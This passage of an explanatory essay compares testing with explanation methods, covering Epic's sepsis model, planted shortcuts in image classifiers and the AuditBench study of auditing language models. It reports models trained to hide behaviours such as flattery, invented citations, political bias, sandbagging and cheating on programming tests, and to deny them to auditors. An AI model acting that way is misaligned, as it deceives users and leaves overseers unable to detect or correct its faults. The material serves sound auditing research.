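A similar problem affected a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic Systems, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

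The Michigan team used new patients and, more importantly, changed what counted as a correct prediction. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and left out any warning that came after a clinician had acted. Repeating Epic's test at more hospitals might never have revealed the problem.

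The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a stricter evaluation, which used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model did no better than chance. Later data can reflect what doctors already suspect, so a warning that depends on it would be of little use to them.

Testing exposed this fault, but an explanation could have done so earlier. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the original sepsis model as a form of logistic regression, so the model was readable in principle. It was a black box to hospitals only because it was proprietary. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and a doctor who saw a list of the inputs could have objected to this at once. But the list would not have shown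 how much of the model's accuracy depended on antibiotics.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which is harder to read than the first because it adds up the results of many decision trees. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was higher at every site. When they counted only warnings that came before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic had therefore greatly reduced the fault without making the model easier to read, and testing was enough to confirm the improvement.

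Hospitals still can't rely on a single figure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have needed to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alarm had sepsis.

The result also depends on whether researchers evaluate each patient or each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 based on every score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient's highest score may come long before anything is wrong. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to act on a current alarm.

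### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these medical cases, the researchers had some idea of what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations work when people don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, they added a hospital tag to every training X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand, so that a network could estimate age from the tag instead of the bones. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

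To confirm that each shortcut had worked, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how often it switched to "before puberty". They classed a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag if it was in the picture. They did much worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. A developer who had only X-rays without a tag would have little chance of learning about the shortcut, because the maps could not highlight a tag that was not in the picture. The maps also often highlighted the tag for networks that did not use it.

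Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then judged dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were as follows.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
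|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected a faulty model only when they had both a warning and the concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective against a shortcut the user doesn't suspect. This is right if the aim is to keep faulty models out of use, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection. But it is a little too strong, because even without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the faulty model but not of the sound one. A developer might treat such doubts as a reason to investigate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds of explanation, also disputes the conclusion and argues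 that some kinds may be effective against unknown shortcuts.

The experiment supports a narrower role for explanations than their advocates often suggest. Once someone suspects that the model relies on a tag, adding the tag to other images and running the model is a more reliable test than looking at a saliency map. If nobody suspects this, testing the model on X-rays from a hospital that doesn't use the tag would probably show that something is wrong, but not what.

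### Searching language models for planted behaviour

Auditors of language models can also practise on faults that other researchers have planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier contests of this kind. In one, by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different levels of access searched a model for a hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The other, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify them, but this alone doesn't show that white-box access would have been enough.

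AuditBench allows many more comparisons because an AI agent does the searching. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

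The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. In most runs it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue a piece of plain text, using prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
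| Have the model write the user's next message, using prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's answer, using prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated these false leads.

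One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 runs, because it got topics to ask about from features for AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the black-box tools with helpers, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

Some failures were the agent's fault. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never asked the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may use such evidence better, so the ranking of the tools could change.

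AuditBench is still good evidence against assuming that white-box access gives auditors an advantage, but it is weaker evidence about faults that arise by accident. The researchers planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment does not measure how often each tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model.

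### Faults that almost never appear

Random testing is weakest when a fault is rare. If one request in 100,000 triggers a fault, the chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one such request is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

The developer would therefore miss the fault about nine times in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 300,000 tests, and a person or program would have to recognise the bad answer. Yet a chatbot that handled ten million requests a day would receive the trigger in about 100 of them.

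A clue can greatly reduce the number of tests. If an auditor suspects that the fault concerns one country's elections, and one in 100 requests on that subject triggers it, 300 tests on the subject give the same 95% chance of finding it. The clue doesn't need to be very reliable. If a white-box tool suggested 50 subjects and only one was right, testing all 50 would take 15,000 requests, a twentieth of the number needed for random testing. *Trust in AI* counts this kind of saving in data among the benefits of interpretability. But a clue can also come from a user's complaint, an expert's guess or a helper model that writes varied prompts.

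White-box tools can also miss a fault if the sampled inputs don't trigger it. The sparse autoencoder in AuditBench worked on the model's activations for 50 general prompts. If none of these contains the trigger, the features connected with the fault may not activate, just as a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. With a readable model such as a rule list, however, a reader can see a rule about a rare finding even if no patient in the test set has it.

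There are two possible ways to detect a hidden behaviour in a large neural network without knowing what triggers it. First, developers can look for traces that the behaviour might leave on ordinary inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after extra training and could infer the subject of that training much better than by questioning the model. This method requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. Second, developers can run a probe while people use the model, so that it responds when the trigger appears. This may prevent the harm, but it doesn't warn anyone before release.

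AuditBench's closest example of a rare fault is a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, when it used a helper's prompts to make the model write users' messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. This result counts against white-box tools, but it covers only one behaviour, and both versions had the weaker training against confessing. AuditBench therefore leaves open whether white-box methods do better on rare faults.

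A better comparison would vary how rare the trigger is. Researchers would use several training methods to plant faults that appear in one request in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million, and mix these models with sound ones. They would also include models that can detect when they are being tested. Some auditors would have only black-box access, while others could also read activations and weights. Both groups would get the same amount of time and computing power, and neither would know which models were faulty.

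If one group found 30% of the faults at a given level of rarity and the other found 50%, the researchers would need about 93 faulty models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Black-box auditors would probably find fewer faults as the triggers became rarer. White-box access would be shown to help if auditors who had it kept finding those faults without wrongly flagging more sound models than black-box auditors did.
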